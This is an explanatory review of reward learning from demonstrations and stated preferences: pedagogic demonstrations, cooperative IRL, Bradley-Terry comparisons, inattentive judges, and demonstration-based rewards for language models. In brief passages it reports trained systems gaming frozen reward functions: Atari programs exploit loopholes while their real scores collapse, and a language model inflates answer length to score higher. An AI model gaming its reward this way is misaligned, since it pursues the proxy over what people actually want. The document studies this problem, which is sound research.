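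Even if someone reports their beliefs completely and honestly, their choice may not show what they want. Suppose a proposer in the ultimatum game offers $6 and says how likely they think each possible offer is to be accepted. If they hold the first belief in Manski's example, they must be fair-minded, and if they hold the third, they must be selfish. If they hold the second, they could be either, because both a fair-minded and a selfish proposer would offer $6, so the observer would also have to ask about fairness.

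## Demonstrations meant to teach

The demonstrators in the earlier sections acted for their own purposes. People act differently when they want an observer to learn something. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, give the example of cooking a chicken. Someone just making dinner cooks it as efficiently as they safely can, but someone teaching a beginner makes sure the beginner sees them wash their hands after touching the raw meat, which signals that the meat must not touch other food.

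A teaching demonstration is partly ordinary behaviour and partly a statement. A cook showing a beginner how to make dinner really is making dinner, but also chooses some movements for what the beginner will infer from them, as a speaker chooses words.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, use a simpler example. A robot knows that people may walk on the pavement, but not whether they may walk on the grass. Both routes get a person to their goal equally well. A person who isn't trying to teach the robot takes each route half the time if the grass is allowed, and keeps to the pavement if it is not. If the robot starts with a 50 per cent probability that the grass is allowed, seeing this person on the pavement lowers it to one third. A person who wants the robot to know that the grass is allowed should therefore walk on it.

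Ho and colleagues' model of showing builds on Bayesian IRL. The probability that a teacher with reward R gives demonstration *d* is

P_show(d | R) ∝ P_observe(R | d)^α,

where P_observe is the probability that an ordinary IRL observer would give to R after seeing *d*, and α measures how strongly the teacher favours informative demonstrations. If the grass is allowed, walking on it gives the true reward a probability of 1, and the pavement gives it 1/3. With α = 1 the teacher walks on the grass 75 per cent of the time, and with α = 3 about 96 per cent.

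### How people show a task

Ho and colleagues tested the model in two online experiments with 60 people each, excluding three in total for missing data. In the first, people moved through a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, and others earned one based on how well a partner did after watching their moves. For a goal above and to the right of the start, going up first was clearer, because going right first could also mean heading for the goal in the lower right corner. For the two goals where the model favoured one approach, people showing a partner the goal took that approach on an average of 1.82 of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for people only doing the task.

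In the second experiment, participants crossed a grid of coloured tiles. They earned 10 points for reaching the goal, and each of three colours was either safe or lost them 2 points per step. All participants knew which colours were safe, and all earned points for their own moves. Those in the showing group also expected a bonus based on the points scored by a learner who would watch them and then cross a different grid.

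| Average | Doing | Showing |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to a tile already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |
| Share of visits to coloured tiles, after the first one | 82% | 87% |
| Variety of colours visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |

Some people who were trying to teach looped back and forth between two safe colours. An efficient route would not include these loops, but they rule out the possibility that the person crossed a penalised tile only because it was on the way. People who were teaching earned about as many points as those who were not, because extra steps on safe tiles carried no penalty. Teaching this way is less attractive when detours take time or effort.

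A standard IRL algorithm still learned the true rewards better from the showing group, even though it assumed that people were only doing the task. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) reports the same effect with human observers. Watching someone who was showing raised observers' odds of judging a colour correctly by a factor of 1.5, while telling them that the demonstrator was trying to communicate raised the odds by a factor of only 1.14. Most of the benefit therefore came from what the teacher did, and observers could learn from it without knowing they were being taught.

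### A game in which only one player knows the reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models demonstration as a game between a human demonstrator and a robot observer. At each step, the human takes action a_H, the robot takes action a_R, and both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). Only the human knows θ, the numbers that describe what the human wants. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches. Because the reward is shared, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn. It also means that a robot that learns someone wants coffee will try to get them coffee, and won't want coffee itself.

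In this game, if the human acts optimally as if alone, the robot's best reply is ordinary IRL. But the human's best reply to a robot that uses IRL may be to act differently, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove with an example about office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The human makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

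Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human very slightly prefers staples.

| The human makes | Value of those items | The robot then makes | Value of those items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51.00 |

Two staples are worth more on their own, but they lead the robot to estimate θ at about 0.25. By making one of each instead, the human gives up 0.02 but gains 4.1 from what the robot does next. This is the better choice whenever 51 exceeds both 92θ and 92(1 − θ), which holds for θ between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. A human who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

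Their grid example shows the same conflict in a longer task. The human moves through a grid where the reward peaks at two points, one higher than the other. The robot must then act alone from a random start. An efficient demonstrator goes straight to the higher peak and stays there, which teaches the robot where the maximum is but little else. A demonstrator who is trying to teach visits both peaks, so the robot learns more about the rewards across the grid and knows what to do when it starts near the lower peak.

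Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared efficient and teaching demonstrations for 500 random reward functions, using a robot that learned through maximum entropy IRL. The teaching demonstrations led to lower regret and more accurate reward estimates. They worked best when the robot's model assumed moderate noise, since different rewards often produce the same optimal behaviour.

These demonstrators were simulated. An optimal pair of strategies also assumes that the players can coordinate perfectly before the human learns θ, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call clearly infeasible in reality. Solving such games also takes a lot of computation. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a much faster method, and teaching emerged in the solutions. But *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that earlier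 work had dealt with only about ten or fewer discrete reward parameters, while its own building game has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible rewards.

### Mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching

A robot that expects to be taught can learn more from each action it sees. If the person on the pavement is a teacher, the robot can conclude that the grass is forbidden, because otherwise they would have walked on it. But the person may just be walking. The table gives the robot's average squared error, which is the squared difference between the probability it assigns to the grass being allowed and the truth (1 if allowed, 0 if forbidden). The averages are for a setting where both cases are equally common and teachers always choose the clearer route.

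| The person | The robot assumes | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches | Teaching | 0 |
| Teaches | Ordinary walking | 0.06 |
| Just walks | Ordinary walking | 0.17 |
| Just walks | Teaching | 0.25 |

The last robot does no better than one that ignores the walk and keeps its initial 50 per cent.

Milli and Dragan prove that this order holds in any game where the two players share a payoff, although neighbouring rows may tie. Write U(H, R) for the payoff, H₀ and H₁ for the ordinary and the teaching person, and R₀ and R₁ for the robots that expect them. Then

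U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The outer inequalities hold because each robot is the best response to the kind of person it is designed for. The middle one holds because a teacher does at least as well with R₀ as an ordinary person does. So mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching is at least as bad as the reverse error.

They then tested both robots on the coloured-tile demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected. As predicted, the robot that expected teaching did significantly worse with people who were only doing the task than the literal robot, which expects ordinary behaviour, did with people who were teaching. More surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the other robot with people who were teaching, though that difference was not significant.

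Part of the explanation is that some people who are told to teach don't do it the way the model predicts. The teaching model fit better for only 70 per cent of them, while the ordinary model fit better for 90 per cent of the people who were just doing the task. In simulations where 70 per cent of people followed the teaching model, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed. Milli and Dragan note that this drop is too small to explain the result, so people must also have departed from the model in ways nobody has identified.

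Giving the robot a model that better predicted people's moves did not help it infer their rewards. Milli and Dragan show why with a constructed data set in which one model assigns the demonstrations four times the probability that another does, but assigns a lower probability to the rewards behind them. A model can become more accurate by better predicting how often people take actions that make their reward clear, but this does not help it infer the reward when their actions are ambiguous.

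Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, defend the robot that expects to be taught. In their example, two blocks are already stacked, the person adds a third and the robot adds the last. The person wants both new blocks beside the stack. The other possible shape is mixed, with one new block beside the stack and one on top. Someone who wants the mixed shape can start in either place, so a literal robot learns little from seeing a block go beside the stack. If it gave the both-beside shape a probability of 20 per cent before the move, it raises that to 33 per cent, puts its own block on top and builds the wrong shape. Starting on top would also spoil the shape, so the person can't get what they want with either move.

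A robot that expects teaching infers that a person who wanted the mixed shape would have started on top, with no disadvantage, so it puts its block beside the stack. The figures below use the same 20 per cent and assume that people who ignore the robot and want the mixed shape start beside the stack half the time.

| Wrong shapes | Literal robot | Robot that expects teaching |
|---|---|---|
| The person ignores the robot | 20% | 40% |
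| The person teaches | 20% | 0% |

The robot that expects teaching makes fewer mistakes if more than half of people teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that this robot is also easier to control, even when its assumption is wrong, because its response depends more on what the person does. Their argument is good for repeated tasks, because after one wrong shape, a person who wanted the mixed one can learn to start on top, whereas someone using the literal robot has nothing else to try. But their results are calculations, and they have not tested whether real people learn the convention.

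### Teachers who are still finding out what they like

People cannot teach a reward function they don't know. *Learning “known” information when the information is not actually known* objects to cooperative IRL's assumption that people know their own reward function. Newer models often keep this assumption. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), for example, the person's preference can differ from round to round, but they always know the current one.

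In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study a person who learns what they like by trying things, such as different ways to arrange a desk. In each round, the person requests an option, the robot chooses that option or another, and only the person finds out how good it was. If the person most often requests whatever has worked best so far, a robot can guarantee that the pair eventually settles on the best option. It does this by choosing what the person has requested most, except for occasional rounds in which it tries each of the options, which become rarer over time.

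A robot that assumes the person already knows what they like would not experiment with alternatives. Suppose a familiar café is always worth 0.5, while each visit to a new one has a 70 per cent chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth 0. The new café is better on average, but someone who judges by results so far will never return if their first visit goes badly. A robot that copies their usual request will then keep taking them to the familiar café.

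Chan and colleagues simulated people who chose among four options in each of 50 rounds and received 1 or 0 each time. The table shows how much a robot's help changed the total reward.

| How the person chooses | Robot models the learning correctly | Robot assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Usually the best option so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats after a 1, switches after a 0 | +3.75 | −1.97 |
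| In proportion to the chance of being best | +0.60 | −0.19 |

The person in the second row learns badly alone but is the easiest to help, because each request reveals whether the last result was good. A robot can use those requests to do as well as if it saw the rewards itself. But a robot with the wrong model of how someone learns can make that person worse off. Nobody tested these robots with real people.

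This answers the objection for preferences that exist but that the person hasn't discovered yet. In the model, each option has a fixed average reward. But if people partly construct their preferences as they choose, there may be no fixed average for either player to find.

### What a teacher cannot correct

Teaching reduces ambiguity about the reward when some demonstration is more likely under the true reward than under the alternatives. It can't distinguish between rewards that produce exactly the same softmax policy, like those of the person who loves the park and the person who loves the walk there, because every detour is equally likely under both. To tell them apart, the teacher would need a second environment, a code agreed in advance, or words.

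Teaching also does not establish premise 4, that the observer knows the environment as the demonstrator sees it. Teaching can still work when the two perceive the environment differently. In a teaching game, *Show or Tell?* (2020) found that such differences harmed teaching by language more than teaching by demonstration, although demonstrations were less likely to convey nuance. But if the teacher is mistaken about the task, the demonstrations will reflect that mistake.

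People can even teach their beliefs about how things work. In another of Ho and colleagues' experiments, some tiles could carry a player over dangerous squares, but they worked either usually or only occasionally, depending on the kind. Players who had to show a partner which kind they had jumped more often and took more risky jumps. A risky jump shows that the player expects it to succeed, even if it fails. The experimenters had told these teachers the truth about the tiles, but a teacher who wrongly believed that the jumps usually worked would have had the same reason to take risks and would have passed on the error.

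An observer who expects teaching may also draw a stronger conclusion from the same mistake. Suppose Alice doesn't know that the building in front of her favourite bakery is unlocked, so she leads a robot to the fast-food chain to show it where to buy her coffee. If the robot assumes that she knows about the building and chooses her less preferred place 5 per cent of the time, it becomes 95 per cent sure that she prefers the chain. If it thinks she is teaching, and therefore expects her to choose wrongly only 1 per cent of the time, it becomes 99 per cent sure. Alice could prevent this by walking up to the building and turning back, to show that she would go in if she could. But she has no reason to do so unless she realises that the robot thinks she can get in.

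## Stated preferences compared with demonstrations

Alice could also say what she wants. If the robot asks whether she would rather have coffee from the bakery or the chain, supposing she could walk into either, she will say the bakery. Her walk to the chain depended on whether she thought the building was unlocked, but her answer doesn't, because the question is about the outcomes and not how to reach them.

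Answers have their own weaknesses. People hurry, misjudge themselves, overlook things and try to make a good impression.

### From answers to a reward function

In machine learning, a stated preference is usually a pairwise comparison, in which a person sees two outcomes and says which is better. Most researchers turn these answers into rewards with a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

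P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))).

This is the softmax rule with two options and a noise scale of 1. Taking log ratios gives R(A) − R(B) = ln(P / (1 − P)), as it did for the traveller's record.

Suppose an interviewer asks the traveller who believed that the ferry ran only half the time which trip they would rather make that day if both were certain to run. The interviewer asks on a hundred mornings, and the traveller chooses the ferry 56 times. The ferry's reward is then ln(56/44), or 0.24, higher than the road's. With the road's reward fixed at 3, the ferry's is 3.24. An observer could work out almost the same value, 3.23, from the record, but only by knowing what the traveller believed.

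The interviewer can also ask about a tunnel that nobody has built, which no demonstration could have covered. If the traveller prefers the tunnel to the road 73 per cent of the time, the tunnel's reward is about 4, and the model predicts that the traveller would prefer it to the ferry 68 per cent of the time. The interviewer can test this prediction by asking more questions.

When there are too many outcomes to score one by one, researchers fit a reward function. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) used pairs of video game clips, each about 1.7 seconds long. The researchers trained a neural network to assign a reward to every moment of a clip, and added these up to get the clip's reward. They adjusted the network to minimise −Σ ln P(preferred clip), counting a tie as half a preference each way.

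Comparisons can also settle some questions that unlimited demonstrations leave open. The person who loves the park and the person who loves the walk there behave identically, but a learner can tell them apart by their answers. When they compare one step of sitting in the park with one step of sitting at home, the first person chooses the park 73 per cent of the time, and the second is indifferent. However, they must judge only what happens in that step. If they also consider what could come next, they are reporting the value of being there, which a learner could mistake for the reward.

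### Answers are choices too

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, argue that comparisons and demonstrations are both choices from a set of options, and that one formula covers them:

P(c | R, C) = exp(βR(ψ(c))) / Σ_c′ exp(βR(ψ(c′))).

Here C is the choice set, β measures how reliably the person picks the better option, and ψ maps an option to robot behaviour. This mapping is needed because a reward function can score a path but not a sentence or a button press.

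| What the person does | The options | What the chosen option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two paths | The two paths shown | That path |
| Demonstrates | Every path they could have taken | That path |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or leaving it alone | The robot staying where it is |
| Gives an instruction | Every instruction they might have given | Any path that obeys it |
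| Praises or scolds the robot | Praise or scolding | The robot's path, or the one they expected |

The meaning of even a plain instruction depends on what else the person could have said. A robot told not to go into the water could obey by never moving. But someone who wanted it to stay still would have said so, and a robot that considers those alternatives will infer that the person didn't mean that.

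On this account, learning from stated preferences depends on premise 3 as much as learning from demonstrations does. The 56 answers in favour of the ferry imply a gap of 0.24 if β is 1, but 0.12 if β is 2. Jeon and colleagues combine several sources by multiplying the probabilities from each, with a separate β for each source. An observer who overrates the reliability of one source will therefore give it too much weight. The formula also does not allow for a person who answers one way and acts another for a systematic reason.

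Comparisons and demonstrations have different strengths because their choice sets differ. The person who writes a comparison knows exactly what the options were, whereas an observer of a demonstration has to guess and may make the choice set errors described earlier. But a comparison rules out few reward functions. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a robot has to reach a goal in a room with a rug. Comparing two paths that both reach the goal can show that the person wants the robot to avoid the rug, but not that they care about the goal. A demonstration shows both, because the person could have stopped anywhere. In simulations where the robot could choose what to request, demonstrations were the best choice while it had little information about the reward, and comparisons became better later, for fine-tuning.

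### Nine Atari games

Ibarz and colleagues trained programs first on demonstrations and then on people's comparisons of clips. They estimated that comparisons yield only a few hundred bits of information per hour of a person's time. People can also judge only what the program happens to do. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must take long detours to collect keys and open doors, a program that starts by pressing buttons at random makes almost no progress, so the judge never sees a clip worth preferring.

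Their program therefore began by imitating an expert player. It then practised while a judge compared clips of its play and the researchers kept updating the reward function. The largest schedule used 6,800 comparisons. In most runs the judge was another program that knew the game's true score, so the researchers could check the results.

With about 1,000 comparisons, the combined method beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. It also played Pong and Enduro better than people do, which even perfect imitation of them could not achieve. Without demonstrations, the program made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

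Demonstrations and comparisons each also lowered performance in at least one game. In Enduro, the expert played rather badly, and the program did worse with the demonstrations. In Private Eye, adding comparisons made the program much worse than imitation alone, unless the researchers also generated comparisons that ranked the expert's clips above the program's. Adding these generated comparisons lowered performance in Breakout, where the expert never used the best strategy, tunnelling behind the wall.

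In some runs, human contractors replaced the simulated judge. These runs did about as well as those with the simulated judge in most games and better in one, but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The researchers had told the contractors to judge only what a clip showed, but the contractors seemed to reward the program for heading in a promising direction, and it got stuck repeating the moves they had approved. In Montezuma's Revenge they also penalised dying, which the game's score does not, though this is an error only if the score is what everyone wants.

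Comparisons collected throughout training also let judges mark down a program's behaviour as soon as it exploited a loophole in the reward function. An expert's recordings can't do this, because they were made before anyone knew what the program would try. When the researchers instead froze a finished reward function and trained a new program on it, the program found loopholes in three games, and its predicted reward rose sharply while its real score collapsed.

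### Saying, paying and clicking

Economists have long compared what people say with what they do. To value something without a market price, such as a cleaner lake, they ask people what they would pay for it. People usually pay less when real money is at stake than others say they would when the same exercise is hypothetical, a gap called hypothetical bias. James Murphy and colleagues reviewed 28 such studies in 2005 and found that the median hypothetical amount was 1.35 times the real one, with some ratios far higher.

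If everyone overstated the value of every lake by 35 per cent, their answers would still rank the lakes correctly but would exaggerate how much they would pay for each one. An observer should therefore be more cautious about answers that weigh a benefit against a cost than about answers that compare two benefits. Behaviour is better evidence of how people weigh benefits against costs, because a traveller who takes the slower route has actually given up the time.

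But behaviour can also be a worse guide than stated preferences. Social media companies rank posts largely by predicted clicks, replies and shares, which amounts to treating these actions as demonstrations of what users want. In an audit published in 2025, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm chose for each user with the latest posts from accounts the user followed, and asked users about both. The algorithm favoured emotional posts hostile to the other political side, and users said these made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political posts it chose over those in the latest posts.

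The audit doesn't prove that users' answers reflected what they wanted and their clicks didn't. Some users may enjoy arguments more than they admit. But people can also reply to an insult by reflex or out of duty, and neither shows that they wanted to see it. Ranking posts by stated preferences instead reduced the anger and hostility, but the researchers found that it might also show people more of what they already agree with. Someone who learned a reward function from only the answers or only the clicks would not discover that the two conflict.

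### Judging what one only partly sees

People also give misleading answers when they miss the difference that matters. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models this by writing the log odds of preferring one option to another as

η + βΔ,

where Δ is the difference in reward that the person would see after considering everything relevant. The attention β can vary from one comparison to the next, and η stands for habits such as favouring the option shown first. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that η is zero and β is always the same. It therefore interprets an even split of answers as a sign that two options are about equally good. They may be, or one may contain a serious flaw that is hard to notice.

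Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. In Xing's example, options A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and habits have no effect. The table uses one of the scales where the result holds.

| Comparison | True difference | Attention | Judges who choose the better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 88% |

In every pair, most judges choose the better option, yet the Bradley–Terry model wrongly ranks B first, and more answers would make that error more certain. When every pair comes up equally often, the model ranks options by the share of comparisons they win. B wins 64 per cent, mostly because its advantage over C is easy to see, while A wins 60 per cent.

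A richer model doesn't solve the problem. Xing proves that any set of rewards can fit any set of answers, given suitable values for attention and habit, much as any reward can fit any behaviour given a suitable planner. Even when the observer knows how attentive the judges are, learning from inattentive judges takes many answers. If βΔ is 0.1, judges choose the better of two options 52.5 per cent of the time, and an observer needs at least 324 answers to keep the risk of picking the wrong one to 5 per cent. Halving the judges' attention roughly quadruples that number.

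Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two language models gave the better answer. If one score per model explained the votes, the log odds around any loop of models would add up to zero. In the table, going from A to B to C and back to A instead gives 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0. Among 15,001 votes on 32 models, such loops made up 4.2 per cent of the variation in the log odds, compared with an average of 2.5 per cent in simulations with sampling noise alone. The excess is statistically significant but small, so a single score per model loses little here. It is also weak evidence of inattention, because, as Xing notes, pooling votes from different people on different questions can produce loops too. Inattention also need not produce loops, for example when no judge ever notices a flaw.

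Sometimes the learner, rather than the person, lacks information. A chatbot has access to what a user types, for instance, but not to the goals and beliefs behind it, which may affect which of two replies the user prefers. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a learner that estimates such hidden facts with an imperfect model of the environment, then fits a Bradley–Terry reward to people's comparisons. The paper's bound on the error in the reward has one part that shrinks as comparisons accumulate and another, due to the imperfect model, that more comparisons do not remove. So even when a question about outcomes bypasses the person's false beliefs, the learner can still misinterpret the answer because of its own.

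Researchers have tested many of the methods in this field on simulated answers. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites Muslimani and Taylor's review of methods published from 2012 to 2024, which found that fewer than half had been tested on people other than their authors. The 2026 paper's own method did only slightly worse with real people's ratings than with simulated ones.

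### Language models without comparisons

Developers have trained language models on both demonstrations and comparisons since OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022. Contractors wrote good answers to a range of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Contractors then ranked several of the model's answers. The researchers fitted a reward function to the rankings and used reinforcement learning to train the model to score well on it. People preferred answers from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

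Because rankings are expensive to collect, researchers have since asked whether the demonstrations could supply the reward function too. *Inverse-RLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) describes writing as a decision process in which the situation is the text so far, an action is the next piece of a word, and the transition function appends that piece to the text. The observer and the writer therefore both know the transition function exactly. This removes one source of trouble with premise 4, although a writer who is wrong about medicine will still demonstrate wrong answers. Supervised fine-tuning is equivalent to behavioural cloning.

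One can train a classifier to tell the demonstrations from the model's own answers, then use it to reward answers that look like demonstrations. Sun and van der Schaar point out that this classifier may learn the demonstrator's favourite verbs and formatting instead of what makes the answers good. They therefore trained theirs to distinguish the model's answers before fine-tuning from its answers afterwards, so that both sets came from the same model.

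GPT-4 wrote about 25,600 demonstrations of harmless answers and 42,700 of helpful ones. After fine-tuning, small models produced several answers to each prompt. Two reward functions, one learned from the demonstrations and the other fitted to human comparisons, each picked the best answer, and GPT-4 compared their choices.

| Task | Demonstration reward wins | Tie | Comparison reward wins |
|---|---|---|---|
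| Harmless answers | 42% | 35% | 23% |
| Helpful answers | 32% | 30% | 38% |

Both rewards clearly improved on fine-tuning alone. On helpfulness, answers picked by the demonstration reward beat ordinary fine-tuned answers 93 per cent of the time.

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) repeatedly fit a Bradley–Terry reward to artificial comparisons, in which the demonstration always beats the model's current answer, and then train the model on that reward. To summarise online posts, they trained a 1-billion-parameter model using 10,000 summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter model as demonstrations. A GPT-4 model rated the smaller model's summaries above the larger model's 24 per cent of the time after fine-tuning and 33 per cent after the new method.

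They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraChat, a collection of dialogues, and tested the reward function on a benchmark that involves picking the better of two answers. Its average accuracy rose from 56 to 70 per cent, but its accuracy on safety fell from 62 to 49 per cent, which is about chance. Perhaps the dialogues contained too few refusals for the reward function to learn from. The baselines were other methods that use only demonstrations, so the experiments do not show how the reward function compares with one fitted to stated preferences.

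More recent work makes the reward easier to inspect. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, gave the classifier only eight features of an answer, including its length, its topics, and another language model's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. They learned separate rewards for adult and child users from 4,000 demonstrations. The table shows how often a judge preferred each trained model's answers to the original model's, excluding ties.

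| Training | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | 79.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then the helpfulness and harmlessness scores as the reward | 73.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then direct training to favour demonstrations over the model's own answers | 82.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then the learned reward | 85.8% |

With a different base model, the ranking changed: the learned reward reached 61.8 per cent, but training on the two scores directly reached 75.9.

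The learned reward worked well only while the researchers kept updating it. When they froze it, the model's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens (pieces of words), because longer answers scored higher. By then the classifier usually rated the model's answers as more expert than the experts' own. Retraining the classifier on the model's latest answers kept the length near 650 tokens. This is the same remedy as in the Atari games, except that it reuses the old demonstrations instead of collecting new judgements from people, so it can only push the model back towards what the demonstrators did.

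### Whose preferences the tests measured

These results suggest that demonstrations contain more information than imitation extracts from them. Whether they can replace stated preferences depends on where the demonstrations came from and who judged the results.

| Experiment | Who wrote the demonstrations | Main judges |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and van der Schaar | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and existing reward models |
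| Zeng and colleagues, summaries | A model trained on human comparisons | A GPT-4 model, a reward model, and human-labelled comparisons |
| Wiliński and colleagues, adult and child users | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |

In every row, the demonstrations came from a language model that developers had already trained partly on people's stated preferences, so those preferences influenced the data from the start. The experiments show that a second model can learn the standards behind those preferences without a new round of questions, which is useful and inexpensive, but not that people's demonstrations could have supplied the standards in the first place.

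Using GPT-4 as a judge raises a similar problem, because it may be biased towards answers that resemble its own, which would help a reward learned from its demonstrations. Wiliński and colleagues used a judge from a different company, but acknowledge that some of the measured gain may reflect the judge's bias towards a certain style or length. The best evidence about people's preferences comes from Zeng and colleagues, whose reward function agreed better with held-out human comparisons of summaries after each round. However, the demonstrator in that study had itself been trained to summarise using human comparisons.

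*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains models to reason from expert demonstrations, using a critic that compares the expert's answers with the model's. On Countdown, a number puzzle, this nearly matched training with an automatic checker. Because the puzzle has right answers, a judge's preference for a certain style can't inflate the score, but for the same reason the result is weak evidence about preferences. None of these experiments ran a direct test, which would have the same people write demonstrations and answer comparisons for the same number of hours, then judge the two resulting models without knowing which was which.

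### Choosing which questions to ask

If people are going to answer questions, the questions should be worth their time. In 2022 Erdem Bıyık and colleagues described a robot that applies Bayesian IRL to demonstrations, then asks for comparisons to narrow down the possible rewards. It picks each question by how much it expects to learn from the answer:

expected information = H(answer) − average of H(answer) over the possible rewards,

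where H is entropy, here in bits. A question is uninformative if every possible reward predicts the same answer, and also if the person would answer at random whatever the reward.

Suppose a robot is carrying Alice's coffee and thinks she is equally likely to mind or not mind the mug passing close to her. It asks her to choose between two paths. If the paths differ only in their distance from her laptop, and she would choose the safer one 95 per cent of the time whether or not she minds, the robot expects to learn nothing about whether she minds. If the paths differ only in their distance from her, she would choose the farther one 90 per cent of the time if she minds and 50 per cent if she doesn't, so her answer gives the robot 0.15 bits of information on average.

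The method carries over any errors in the demonstrations. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, consider someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee, guiding it carefully around a laptop but ignoring how close it comes to people. Ordinary IRL would infer that closeness to people doesn't matter or is even desirable, and the robot would use up its first questions correcting this mistake. Their robot detects which features the person neglected and treats them as unknown. It keeps what it learned from the demonstrations about the features the person attended to, and assumes that features irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to an apple on the table, have weights near zero. It also tells the person which feature it is unsure about.

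In simulations, discarding the misleading evidence increased the reward earned after five questions by 13 per cent compared with the standard method. Directing the judge's attention helped at first, but when only one feature had been neglected, results peaked after a few questions and then declined, because answers about that feature alone cannot show how to weigh it against the other features.

Merker and colleagues then tested both ideas on twelve people, who answered ten questions per task. Each idea significantly improved the learned reward, and using both improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer. The participants reported far less physical effort than a separate group who had corrected a robot by moving its arm (3.8 against 31.7 on the researchers' scale), though their overall workload was not significantly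 lower. One participant was unsure how much weight to give the named feature against the others, the same difficulty found in the simulations.

The researchers had told the participants what to want: an upright mug, close to the table and away from the laptop and the person. This meant the correct answer was known, but the study therefore measured how well people can convey a goal they are given, not how well they can report their own. The robot also began with a list of features that might matter and could ask only about those. If Alice were mainly worried about the arm's noise while she is on the phone, comparing distances would not reveal it, but she might mention it if the robot asked whether anything else bothered her.
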